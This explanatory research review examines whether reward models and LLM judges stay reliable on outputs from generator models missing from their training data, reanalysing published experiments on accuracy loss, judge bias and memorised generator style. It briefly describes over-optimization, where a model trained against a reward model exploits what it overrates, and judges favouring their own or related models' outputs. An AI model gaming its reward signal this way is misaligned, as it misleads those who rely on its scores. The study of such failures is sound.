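# Do learned judges generalize to outputs from systems absent from their training data?

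## What is a learned judge, and what counts as a system it has never seen?

A learned judge is a trained model that scores or compares the outputs of other systems. Developers use one when no simple rule can determine quality, such as whether a chatbot's answer is helpful or a translation keeps the meaning of its source. People can judge this, but they are slow and expensive. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that a single human preference label costs about a dollar or more, while one from a language model costs less than a cent. Learned judges now do much of the ranking of AI systems and also provide the training signal for many of them.

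A learned judge is trained on examples from particular systems. A *generator* is a system whose outputs a judge assesses, and it is *unseen* by that judge if the examples the judge learned to judge from included none of its outputs. Much evaluation concerns unseen generators because people mostly want to know about new models. Whether a judge generalizes to them, meaning that its verdicts stay reliable, depends on how the judge learned and on what is new about the generator.

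### Reward models, LLM judges and learned metrics

A reward model gives a response a single number. Its training data are preference pairs: two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person (or another model) preferred. Developers usually start from a language model and attach a small layer that turns its final internal state into a score. To connect scores with preferences they use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

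p(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the formula gives A a probability of about 0.69. Training adjusts the model to make the observed labels more probable. The penalty for one pair is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is 0.37 if the labeller chose A and 1.17 if the labeller chose B, so a choice of B would move the scores further.

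Only the difference between the two scores matters. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 0.69, so a reward of 1.2 means nothing by itself. Training constrains the scores only through the comparisons in the dataset. It doesn't directly constrain the score of a response unlike any in the dataset, which depends on whichever features the model learned.

Reward models have two main uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the language model to raise the scores. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. Reward models are also used beyond text. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, describes ImageReward, which was trained on experts' preferences among generated images and then used to tune an image generator.

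An LLM judge is a language model that grades or compares outputs. A *prompted* judge is a general model used as it is. It receives instructions, a question and one or two responses, and writes a verdict, often after a short explanation. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested ten language models as judges in four formats, including a score from 0 to 100, a verbal grade and a comparison with a fixed rival response. The choice of format affected the resulting rankings nearly as much as the choice of model, so the "judge" is the model together with its prompt.

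A *fine-tuned* judge is a model that has had further training in judging. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common recipes. They start with pairs of responses for which the better response is already known. A "teacher" model judges each pair several times and writes out its reasons, and comparing its judgments with the known answers separates the right ones from the wrong ones. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the new judge to imitate the right judgments. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to favour right judgments over wrong ones. Some newer recipes drop the teacher and use reinforcement learning to reward each correct verdict.

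Both sorts of LLM judge produce leaderboards, and both can also label preference data or reward a model in training, so Wu classes them as "generative reward models". LLM judges and reward models differ more in how they are built than in how they are used. Reward models can also rank systems, and Gera and colleagues found several small ones that did so about as well as much larger language models.

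Learned metrics are an older and narrower kind of learned judge, trained on human ratings to score the outputs of one task. COMET, for machine translation, takes the source sentence, the candidate translation and usually a human reference translation, and predicts the rating a human would give. Similar models, trained on listeners' scores, predict how natural synthetic speech sounds. These metrics are typically trained on outputs from systems that took part in past evaluation campaigns, so their training data doesn't include systems built after those campaigns.

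### What can change in the judge's input

A learned judge takes in a question and either one response to score, (Q, R), or two to compare, (Q, R₁, R₂). In translation, the source sentence serves as the question. Singh and colleagues formalized a split between the distribution of questions and the distribution of responses. The *response distribution* is the range of outputs that a given set of generators produces, including their style, errors and quality.

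The questions and the responses can change independently. Suppose a judge was trained on school-level mathematics problems answered by 2024 models. Testing it on Olympiad problems answered by the same models would change the questions, while testing it on the original problems answered by a 2026 model would change the responses. In practice, both tend to change together because people give new models harder work. If a judge does badly on a new model's answers to a new benchmark, we can't tell from that result alone which change caused it. An experimenter has to hold the questions fixed to isolate the effect of an unseen generator.

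### Four ways to be unseen

Generators can be new to a judge in very different ways. The mildest case should be a new model from a known family, such as the next release in a series whose earlier models supplied training examples, because it will probably share much of their phrasing and many of their typical mistakes.

A model from a new family, or one that works by a new method, may write differently and make different mistakes, so cues that tracked quality in the old outputs may no longer do so. The method can matter a great deal. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports a case from document search involving rankers, which are systems that order documents by relevance. Human judgments placed a set of "oracle" rankers above rankers based on language models, but LLM judges completely reversed that order. The error depends on the type of system, although the judges' similarity to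 the rankers they favoured may explain it better than novelty does.

A stronger model's mistakes are rarer and often subtler, so the judge's accuracy may fall either because the responses are unfamiliar or because they are harder to tell apart. A second judge, trained on the strong model's own outputs, is a useful control. If it does no better than the first, unfamiliarity probably didn't cause the drop.

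Another kind of unseen system is a model trained against the judge. Training pushes the model's outputs towards whatever the judge scores highly, including outputs it overrates. Lambert describes the reward signal in RLHF as at best a proxy for what people want, which leaves training prone to *over-optimization*, where the score keeps rising after true quality has stopped improving. Even if the judge's training data included outputs from the original model, the outputs it must now score are different.

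These cases overlap. A company's next flagship model can be stronger than the last, come from a changed training method and have a close relative of the judge as its reward model. A new name also doesn't guarantee new kinds of output. *Preference Leakage* (2025) examines "student" models trained on text written by another language model. If that model is related to the judge, the judge can inflate the student's score. Such a student counts as unseen, but its responses may closely resemble ones already familiar to the judge.

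### Why "unseen" blurs for prompted judges

Anyone can check which generators supplied the training examples for a learned metric, or for a reward model with a published dataset, but a prompted LLM judge comes with no such list. If the definition is read strictly, every generator is unseen for a general model that was never trained to judge, which makes the definition trivial.

A recent learned judge has very likely read text from many generators during pretraining, the initial stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The web is the largest source of text for training language models, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. The estimate is based on a sample of 5.1 million pages and corrected for the detectors' error rates.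 It is less clear how this exposure affects the judge, because reading a model's text teaches its style but provides no ratings of the text's quality.

The premise that general models lack training on judging is also doubtful. Lambert writes that the leading models receive extensive training for this task, because AI companies need it internally and customers rely on it. Outsiders seldom know whose outputs that training used. The safest remaining test is whether the generator was released after the judge's training ended. If it was, its outputs cannot have been in the judge's data, unless the same company built both and had access to early versions. The data may still include outputs from the generator's predecessors.

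### Pairs and rankings

Checking a judge requires *ground truth*, which can be expert human ratings, a known correct answer or a formal check. *Pair-level accuracy* is the share of output pairs in which the judge picks the better output according to the ground truth.

LLM judges complicate this measure because many of them are sensitive to presentation order. To measure *consistent accuracy*, evaluators show the judge each pair twice, with the responses swapped, and count a success only if it is right both times. Random verdicts score 25%, since two independent guesses must both be right. A judge that always picks the first response scores 50% on pair-level accuracy, averaged over the two orders, and zero on consistent accuracy. The two figures are not interchangeable, because a pair-level accuracy of 60% is compatible with any consistent accuracy from 20% to 60%.

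People who compare models usually care less about single pairs than about which system is better overall. *System-level agreement* is how well the judge's ranking of systems matches the human or true ranking. A common statistic for this is Kendall's τ. Without ties, it is the share of system pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders, so it runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

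A judge can be good at comparing pairs of outputs but bad at ranking systems, or the reverse. Suppose three hypothetical systems are, from best to worst, A, B and C. Judge 1 has a 35% chance of getting each verdict wrong, whichever systems are involved. Judge 2 is always right when comparing A with B, but it is biased toward C's style and picks C in some comparisons that C should lose.

| | Truth | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
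|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 70% | 56% | 70% |
| B beats C | 70% | 56% | 45% |
| A beats C | 80% | 59% | 45% |
| Pair-level accuracy | – | 65% | 80% |
| Ranking | A, B, C | A, B, C | C, A, B |
| Kendall's τ | – | 1 | −0.33 |

Judge 1 errs in both directions. It credits A with 65% of its true wins over B and, wrongly, with 35% of its true losses, so A's measured win rate is 0.65 × 70% + 0.35 × 30% = 56%. A's margin shrinks but it still leads, and more questions will make the lead clearer. Judge 2 is right far more often but ranks the worst system first, and more questions would only make that wrong ranking look more certain.

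Judge 1's success depends on how far apart the systems are. If the true win rate is 70%, Judge 1 gives 56%, and about 270 comparisons are enough to distinguish that from a tie at the usual 95% confidence level. If the true win rate is 52%, it gives 50.6%, and almost 27,000 comparisons are needed. *The Progress Illusion* finds a similar problem in real LLM judges, whose correlation with human judgments becomes worryingly low when the systems being compared perform similarly.

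Both patterns occur in real data. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five language models re-judge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the responses of two anonymous systems. On single verdicts, all five agreed poorly with the voters. The median Cohen's κ, a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.22. Some of this disagreement must be noise in the votes, since only one user voted on each comparison. The judges differed much more in how closely their rankings of the nine systems matched the voters' ranking. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a κ of 0.30 but a τ of 0.89, reversing only 2 of the 36 system pairs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had a τ of 0.17, reversing 15 pairs, and favoured Anthropic's systems much more strongly than the voters did.

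Gera and colleagues measured errors of Judge 2's kind across the 59 systems for which they had human votes as well as judges' scores. They define a judge's bias towards a system as the average gap between the judge's win rates for that system and humans' win rates for it. (For C in the table, the gap is 30 points.) After correcting for some judges' general tendency to exaggerate differences, they found biases that many judges shared. Most judges favoured Athene-70B, often by enough to rank it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking, but its median place in the judges' rankings was 38th. Some of these gaps may have other causes, because the humans voted on a different, though similar, set of questions. Still, judges whose bias varied more from system to system also tended to be worse at ranking the systems. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good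 outputs of others, is a familiar error of this type.

In the worst case, a high agreement rate gives little assurance that a judge ranks models correctly. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) point out in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a bias of the same size for every model leaves the ranking intact, but a bias that differs between models can overturn it. They prove that a judge which agrees with the ground truth on a share r of cases is guaranteed to order two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 90% agreement that is 20 percentage points, while leading models are often only a few points apart. Actual errors are seldom distributed as badly as in this worst case. But an agreement rate measured on older systems cannot rule out a bias towards a new one, so a judge that ranked the older systems correctly may still misplace the new one.

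## Do judges fine-tuned on older models assess newer ones correctly?

Judges fine-tuned on older models mostly assess newer ones correctly, with a small but consistent loss of accuracy. The best evidence comes from Singh and colleagues, who trained judges on the responses of weaker language models and tested them on the responses of stronger ones, with the questions held fixed. They conclude that judges trained on older responses struggle with newer ones, but they base this largely on a drop in accuracy that also appears in models with no training as judges. A better test, using their published accuracies, shows that judges do lose some accuracy on unfamiliar generators, but much of what they learned in training carries over.

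### The experiment

The questions came from two collections with known answers. DeepScaleR has 40,000 Olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro has 12,000 multiple-choice questions that depend more on knowledge, in fields such as law and psychology. Nine open models answered each question 20 times. On DeepScaleR, four "weak" models answered correctly 17–26% of the time and five "strong" models 42–50%. The same split appeared on MMLU-Pro.

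The experiment used weak models to represent current systems and strong models to represent future ones. Most of the strong models were successors or larger relatives of the weak ones, such as Gemma 3 after Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 after Qwen2. The experiment therefore tests judges on the kind of unseen generator closest to their training data, a new model from a known family.

Each judge saw pairs of responses, one right and one wrong, and had to pick the right one. Both responses in a pair came from the same generator, so a judge couldn't succeed by learning which model's style tends to go with correct answers. But if a judge overrates everything a certain model writes, the error cancels within each pair, so the experiment can't detect this bias, which can distort rankings of systems.

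Singh and colleagues trained judges from three general backbone models: Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B. They trained each backbone on judgments written by GPT-4o, with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), with direct preference optimization (DPO), and with both. No backbone judged its own responses. For each combination of backbone and method, they trained one judge on weak responses and another on strong ones, using 70,000 DeepScaleR examples per judge. On MMLU-Pro they trained only the two Mistral backbones, with 10,000 examples. This gives nine settings on DeepScaleR and six on MMLU-Pro. Each test set had 2,500 pairs, shown in both orders, and the scores are consistent accuracies.

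### Four measures of shelf life

A(t, e) is the consistent accuracy of a judge trained on responses of type t and tested on responses of type e, where each type is weak (w) or strong (s). The four combinations of t and e yield four differences in accuracy, which the table gives in percentage points for questions absent from the training data. The means are calculated from the published accuracies.

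| Measure | Formula | DeepScaleR: range (mean) | MMLU-Pro: range (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | A(w, s) − A(w, w) | −6.2 to −0.9 (−3.6) | −1.8 to −0.1 (−0.9) |
| RefreshAdvantage | A(s, s) − A(w, s) | 0.3 to 7.6 (4.1) | 1.3 to 4.4 (2.7) |
| BackCompatibility | A(s, w) − A(w, w) | −3.3 to 2.1 (−1.1) | −0.2 to 1.4 (0.7) |
| CompatibilityShift | A(s, w) − A(s, s) | −3.4 to 1.9 (−1.6) | −2.0 to −0.4 (−1.0) |

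In all 15 settings, judges trained on older models' responses are less accurate on newer models' responses than on older ones (FutureProof measures this change). Training a judge on the newer responses instead improves accuracy on them in every setting (RefreshAdvantage measures this gain).

Singh and colleagues write that Mistral-24B with DPO had the largest gain, 7.6 points, and take this as a sign that larger judges benefit more from fresh data. But their accuracy table lists that gain for Ministral-8B with SFT and DPO combined. In the table, Mistral-24B with DPO gained 4.4 points, less than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which gained 7.0.

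These losses are small compared with what the judges gained from training on old data. On strong DeepScaleR responses, judges trained on older, weak responses scored on average 19.3 points higher than their untrained backbones, while those trained on newer, strong responses scored 23.3 points higher. Training on old data therefore gave about 83% of the improvement from training on new data, and the proportion for MMLU-Pro is almost the same. However, the proportion varies a lot between settings. Llama-3.1-8B trained with DPO improved less than half as much with old data as with new data.

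The other two measures are backward-looking. BackCompatibility measures the change in accuracy on old responses when a new judge replaces the old one. This change is very small, so Singh and colleagues describe the new judges as drop-in replacements. That is a fair description of their average accuracy, but two equally accurate judges can be right about different pairs. The old and new versions of Ministral-8B with DPO were right about 56% and 57% of the weak pairs, which would be possible even if the two were right together on only 14% of them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of how scores change when evaluators replace an LLM judge, found that some items change places in the ranking, which no overall adjustment of the scores can undo. Anyone who swaps judges midway through a series of evaluations may have to judge the earlier outputs again.

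### Unfamiliar responses or harder ones?

The strong responses may be harder to judge, which would lower FutureProof even for a judge that generalizes perfectly. The weak and strong test sets used the same questions, so the questions can't explain the drop. But *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that a generator's ability determines how easily a language model can detect the generator's errors.

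The backbone models, prompted to judge before any training as judges, lost between 2.7 and 4.7 points when they moved from weak DeepScaleR responses to strong ones. Their average loss was 3.5 points, against 3.6 for the judges trained on weak responses. Stale training data can't explain the drop in the untrained models, so by this comparison the raw drop is largely due to task difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, the untrained models lost slightly more than the trained ones.

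A cleaner measure asks whether fresh training data helps *more* on the new responses than on the old ones:

Interaction = [A(s, s) − A(w, s)] − [A(s, w) − A(w, w)]

This is RefreshAdvantage minus BackCompatibility. If strong responses are harder for both judges by the same amount, that amount cancels within the first bracket. If strong responses are better training data in general, the benefit appears in both brackets and also cancels. The remainder is the benefit of training a judge on the same kind of response it evaluates.

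Singh and colleagues don't report this measure, but they publish all four terms. Here is the calculation for Ministral-8B with SFT and DPO combined, on DeepScaleR:

| | Weak responses | Strong responses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.81 | 29.14 | −4.67 |
| Trained on weak responses | 56.72 | 53.26 | −3.46 |
| Trained on strong responses | 58.82 | 60.86 | +2.04 |
| Gain from strong data over weak data | +2.10 | +7.60 | **5.50** |

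The judge fine-tuned on older models' outputs lost 3.46 points of accuracy on newer models' outputs, but the untrained model lost 4.67, so the judge's drop is not by itself evidence that it failed to generalize. Fine-tuning on newer outputs raised accuracy on them by 7.60 points. The same data also raised accuracy on the older outputs by 2.10 points, so only the remaining 5.50 points (the interaction) reflect the benefit of familiarity with the newer models.

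It is positive in all nine DeepScaleR settings, ranging from 2.2 to 8.8 points with a mean of about 5.2, and in all six MMLU-Pro settings, with a mean of about 1.9. In 14 of these 15 settings, the weak-trained judge did best on weak responses and the strong-trained judge did best on strong ones. Difficulty alone can't produce this crossover, because it would affect both judges in the same direction.

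The interaction includes the mismatch penalty twice, once for each judge. If the penalty is the same for both, each judge loses about 2.6 points on DeepScaleR and 1.0 on MMLU-Pro. That would leave only about one point of the 3.6-point raw drop for difficulty, far less than the estimate from the untrained models. The two estimates rest on different assumptions, and these data don't settle which is closer. Training may change which responses are hard for a judge. The untrained models are also an imperfect baseline because some score barely above chance. Llama-3.1-8B got 30.8% on weak responses and 27.8% on strong ones, where random verdicts get 25%, so its accuracy had little room to fall. A penalty for unfamiliar generators is therefore well supported, but its share of the raw drop is uncertain.

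The smallest interactions could also easily be due to chance. With 2,500 test pairs, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of one point, and an interaction calculated from four such accuracies could have a standard error of about two points. All 15 results are positive, which is harder to attribute to chance, although the settings share questions and generators and so aren't independent.

The experiment is also narrow in scope. The judges were small open models, the largest with 24 billion parameters, and the generators date from 2024 and early 2025. Every pair had one objectively correct answer. Judges trained on preferences about tone, helpfulness or good writing could become outdated faster or slower, and reward models may behave differently.

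### Updating an old judge

A developer can train an old judge a little further on new responses instead of training a new judge from scratch. Singh and colleagues tried this on DeepScaleR with the three DPO judges. They conclude that this continual training adapts judges to the new responses well enough to remove most of the advantage of retraining from scratch for the two Mistral backbones.

Their accuracies point the other way. These are the results on strong responses to unseen questions:

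| Backbone | Old judge | Old judge after updating | New judge trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

Updating helped the Llama judge but did almost nothing for the other two, and all three remained about four points behind a judge trained from scratch. The near-zero values in the paper match the updated judge's gain over the old judge, not the gap between the updated judge and the one trained from scratch, on which the conclusion depends.

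The paper's other signs of improvement are also weaker than they appear. FutureProof moved closer to zero after the update, but for Ministral-8B this happened because accuracy on weak responses fell by 1.1 points while accuracy on strong responses did not change. CompatibilityShift also rose, but for a single judge it is FutureProof with the sign reversed. A rise in it means the updated judges still did better on old responses than on new ones.

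A longer update might have worked better. This one lasted about 1,000 training steps, compared with 2,800 for a judge trained from scratch. It also used a setting that keeps DPO closer to the judge's starting point. With the looser setting used for the other judges, updating lowered both Mistral judges' accuracy on strong responses to unseen questions, by 1.7 and 3.0 points.

The update raised all three judges' accuracy by 2.5 to 3.3 points on strong responses to questions already in the training data. For the two Mistral judges, most of that gain did not carry over to other questions.

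### New questions cost more than new generators

Singh and colleagues also compared how the judges did on fresh responses to questions from the training data and on responses to questions the judges had never seen, keeping the generators the same. On DeepScaleR, the trained judges did worse on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by 4.9 points on average and by 10.2 in the worst case. The drop was smaller on MMLU-Pro, between 1.2 and 4.5 points.

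Differences in difficulty explain little of the loss on new questions. The untrained models' accuracy on the unseen DeepScaleR questions was between 1.7 points lower and 0.4 points higher than on the seen ones, so the two sets were about equally hard. The average loss on new questions is therefore larger than the loss from mismatched generators, which seems to be about 2.6 points.

A likely reason is that judges memorize answers. A judge that has seen several right and wrong solutions to a problem can learn the answer and then recognize it in a new response without checking the reasoning. Accuracy tended to drop most for the judges that had learned most from training. The drops were largest for Mistral-24B with the recipes that included DPO, and smaller with SFT alone. Singh and colleagues don't test this explanation directly. If it is right, a judge's accuracy on a familiar benchmark will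 overstate its ability even when the generator is new. An evaluator who introduces a new model and a new benchmark together should expect each to lower the judge's accuracy.

### Fine-tuned judges against prompted ones

In this experiment, fine-tuning Mistral-24B on weak responses with SFT and DPO combined raised its score on strong responses from 38.0% to 65.2%. But every judge was trained and tested on the same task, choosing the correct one of two solutions. Fine-tuned judges have a much weaker record on the more varied work that judges often have to do.

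An early warning came from Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, who compared four fine-tuned judges of 7 to 13 billion parameters with a prompted GPT-4. All of these models are now several generations old. On their own test sets, the fine-tuned judges came fairly close to GPT-4, and one beat it. JudgeLM, for example, scored 82.4% on its own test against GPT-4's 84.2%. (GPT-4 had also supplied the labels for that test, so it measures imitation of GPT-4 as much as good judgment.)

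Differences were much larger when the task changed. Prometheus, a judge trained to score one response at a time, was right only 24.6% of the time when asked to choose between two responses from JudgeLM's test set. Having it score each response separately and comparing the scores raised this to 54.2%. On conversations with several turns, the four judges scored between 48.7% and 55.2%, and GPT-4 scored 66.9%. The fine-tuned judges did worst on pairs in which the wrong response looked better on the surface, for instance because it was longer or more fluent. They picked the correct response in 16.5% to 46.8% of cases, which is worse than guessing, while GPT-4 did so in 64.2% to 76.6%.

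Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning turns judges such as JudgeLM and PandaLM into "task-specific classifiers", which fit patterns in their training data and lose the ability to follow other instructions. To test this, they trained DeBERTa, a text classifier about a twentieth of JudgeLM's size, on the same data. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's own test, against 82.4% for JudgeLM. New judges of three different designs agreed with one another much more than with GPT-4. When the prompt asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain their reasoning before the verdict, both still answered in their original format.

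This evidence about unseen generators is only indirect, because the tests changed the format, the questions and the criteria, usually several at once. GPT-4 was also far more capable than the four judges' base models, so its lead can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone. A comparison with a general model of similar size is fairer.

*CompassJudger-2* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compares RISE-Judge-7B, a fine-tuned judge from the Qwen2.5 series, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the general model of the same size and series. On RewardBench, an established benchmark of response pairs, the fine-tuned judge scored 88.2% and the general model 79.7%. On JudgerBenchV2, a newer benchmark built from real user queries and the responses of ten high-performing models, the general model scored higher, with 57.1 against 46.1. The 32-billion-parameter versions showed the same reversal.

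The newer generators are not the only possible cause, because the questions and the source of the labels also changed. The ground truth in JudgerBenchV2 is the majority verdict of three prompted language models, which may favour judges that still behave like general models. Zhang and colleagues note that many models have overfitted to RewardBench, which would inflate the fine-tuned judges' lead there.

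Fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a judge this much. Zhang and colleagues trained their own 7-billion-parameter judge on a broad mixture of judging tasks and general instructions. They also replaced outdated verdicts in the older data with new ones from a stronger model, keeping only the new verdicts that agreed with human labels. The resulting judge beat Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on both benchmarks. However, their 32-billion-parameter judge scored slightly lower than its general counterpart on JudgerBenchV2, at 62.2 against 63.0.

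More recent comparisons fit the view that fine-tuning helps a judge most on the task it was trained for. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested specialized judges on custom criteria, such as whether a response could harm a brand, and each did worse on average than a prompted Qwen2.5 7B. *JudgePanel* (2026) reports that even specialized judges with 70 billion parameters have no consistent advantage over general models across benchmarks. In *CompliBench* (2026), by contrast, a small judge fine-tuned to find where a dialogue system breaks its guidelines beat GPT-5 at that task on two of three measures in every domain tested.

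The training recipe also matters, even when judges share a base model. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared the instability of verdicts from two judges built from the same 3-billion-parameter model. The base model had an instability score of 0.53, compared with 0.25 for M-Prometheus and 0.52 for JudgeLRM.

### Judges that reason

Judges trained by reinforcement learning might assess newer models more accurately, because they develop their own reasoning instead of learning to imitate a teacher's comments on particular responses. No direct replication of the weak-and-strong experiment with these judges appears to have been published by December 2026, and the evidence from related studies is mixed.

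The most favourable result is from *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tested judges that assess images as well as text. A judge trained by SFT on several tasks did badly on a pairwise format absent from its training, although the underlying task was familiar. The judge trained by reinforcement learning did much better. But *JudgePanel* reports that judges trained only by reinforcement learning do worse than SFT-based judges of similar size, and concludes that judges need good supervised training before reinforcement learning.

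*RoboJudge* (2026) trained a judge of generated robot videos with SFT, then reinforcement learning. On an outside benchmark, the correlation between the judge's scores and the benchmark's ratings of physical common sense rose from 0.18 for the untrained model to 0.30 after SFT and 0.35 after reinforcement learning. On a second outside benchmark, SFT nearly doubled the untrained model's score, but reinforcement learning then reversed some of the gain. Most of the improvement on both benchmarks came from SFT, which counts against any simple rule that supervised judges memorize and reinforcement-trained judges generalize.

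Judges can get some of the benefit of reasoning without training on judging data. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared small Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. With it on, the 4-billion-parameter model was about 10 points more accurate on RewardBench, and its verdicts were more stable when the order of the responses was swapped. A prompted judge has no judging examples that could become outdated, but the study didn't vary the generators, so it doesn't show whether the advantage holds as they improve.

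Another approach is to learn checks written as code. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) used outputs from GPT-4.1 alone to learn sets of small Python programs that test whether an output is correct, then applied these programs to outputs from unseen models. The programs often transferred well, including to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not dependably. On ComplexFuncBench, one of the study's benchmarks, they brought no gain or a slight loss for GPT-5.4 and its smaller version.

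## Do reward models learn quality or the habits of the models they were trained on?

Reward models learn both quality and the habits of the models they were trained on, and the usual tests cannot separate the two. Many preference datasets mix responses from different generators, so a reward model can do well by learning which generators' responses tend to win. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, both responses in a pair came from the same generator, so recognizing the generator did not help the judge.

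### How authorship becomes a shortcut

Suppose model A's answers beat model B's in 80% of the training pairs. A reward model could score answers on style alone, giving each answer in A's style a bonus of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that bonus gives A an 80% chance of winning each pair, which matches its record. The reward model would then pick the winner 80% of the time. Testing it on new pairs from A and B wouldn't reveal that its scores don't depend on quality, because A usually wins those too.

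The bonus becomes a problem when the reward model scores a new model, C. If C shares A's habits, such as bold headings and long lists, its answers get the bonus whether or not they are good. If C writes like B, its answers start 1.39 points behind. If C writes like neither, the reward model has learned no value for its style, and C's scores depend on whatever else the reward model has learned.

Reward models learn such surface cues through normal training. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which studies a reward model trained on the widely used Skywork preference dataset, points out that these cues "genuinely predict the chosen response" in the training data. The training loss rewards any feature that predicts the label, whether that feature causes the preference or merely accompanies it.

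### What reward models memorize

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for shortcuts by measuring *counterfactual memorization* (CM). This is the difference that a pair's presence in the training data makes to the verdict on that pair:

CM = E[p(y⁺ ≻ y⁻) | pair in training data] − E[p(y⁺ ≻ y⁻) | pair held out]

Here y⁺ is the response the user chose, y⁻ is the one the user rejected, p is the Bradley–Terry probability and E is an average over several reward models. If the average probability for the chosen response is 0.85 with the pair in training and 0.35 without it, CM is 0.5, and the reward models got the pair right only by memorizing it. If the averages are 0.90 and 0.88, the reward models needed almost no memorizing, because they could already predict the result from patterns in other pairs.

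Estimating both averages takes many reward models, so Verhoeven and colleagues drew 25 overlapping subsets of each dataset and trained a separate reward model on each subset, starting from the same small language model, Llama-3.2-1B. Each pair appeared in 20 subsets and was absent from five. They split the data by user, so no user's choices appeared in both the training and held-out data.

The study used two datasets of human preferences. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs, and its users began each conversation by rating responses from a pool of 21 models. Community Alignment contributed 137,000 pairs, and one model wrote all of its responses.

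Verhoeven and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward models' performance on each pair from features such as length, tone and the identity of the two generators, to find out what made a pair easy or hard. On PRISM, generator identity had the largest influence on the predictions for both training and held-out pairs. Its average contribution to predicted memorization was 0.45, compared with 0.25 for the strength of the user's preference and 0.20 for length and complexity. The reward models never saw the generators' names, so they can only have picked up identity from the text.

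Upsets, in which a usually preferred model's answer lost, are the most telling cases. The reward models did moderately worse on upsets in their training data and much worse on new ones. They had memorized the exceptions in that data, but on new pairs they still tended to score the usually preferred model's answer higher.

A reward model that assessed quality well would show some of this pattern too, because some upsets are votes that most other users would have cast the other way, and a good judge should disagree with those votes. Generator identity also isn't the strongest factor on every measure. Used alone, it explained 12% of the variation in held-out performance and 2% of the variation in memorization, while the strength of the user's preference explained 30% and 21%.

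The experiment also used a 1-billion-parameter model and only two datasets, although the same features were most important in a smaller run with a 3-billion-parameter model. Its results are associations and don't prove what caused a verdict. Verhoeven and colleagues also trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on PRISM peaked at 65% after one pass and ended at 63%. Training past the peak is appropriate for studying memorization but may exaggerate it.

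The evidence has a larger gap for unseen generators. The study split the data by user, so all 21 generators almost certainly appeared in every training subset. The results show that generators' habits affect verdicts on new pairs from known generators, but the effect on verdicts about a 22nd generator's outputs is an inference. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend that benchmarks hold out some generators.

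Training on responses from a single generator doesn't stop reward models from learning shortcuts either. On Community Alignment, where authorship could not help, the reward models did much worse on held-out pairs from less-educated users. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or choice of topics. Nearly all of them were recruited in a second wave, so the reward models seem to have memorized an artifact of how the dataset was collected.

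### A small model that reward models overrate

Among the earlier work that Verhoeven and colleagues cite is a direct study of model identity by Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM*. It compared the scores from five reward models with ratings from Chatbot Arena. These are Elo ratings, as in chess, so the gap between two models' ratings implies how often one should beat the other:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo_R − Elo_O)/400))

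P is the expected win rate of model O against a reference model R, and P̂ is the win rate that the reward model's scores imply. The "mismatch degree" is |P̂ − P| / max(P, 1 − P).

The worst mismatch involved Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small 9-billion-parameter model tuned on preference data. It is rated 1216 and GPT-4o-mini is rated 1272, so it should win 42% of their comparisons. The Skywork reward model had a mismatch of 0.639, which corresponds to a win rate of about 79%. Three of the other four reward models had mismatches between 0.5 and 0.56, and the fifth had 0.162. The LLM judge behind the AlpacaEval leaderboard also ranked Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO above GPT-4o, with win rates of 72.4% and 57.5% respectively.

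Zhu and colleagues then scored all 228 models on AlpacaEval. Many of the 60 with the highest scores were small models that had undergone preference optimization. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reward models favour a whole class of generators, probably because these share training methods or data. Part of this bias may therefore come from training generators to score well with a judge, and not from unfamiliar style alone. The comparison with Arena ratings is imperfect because those ratings came from different questions.

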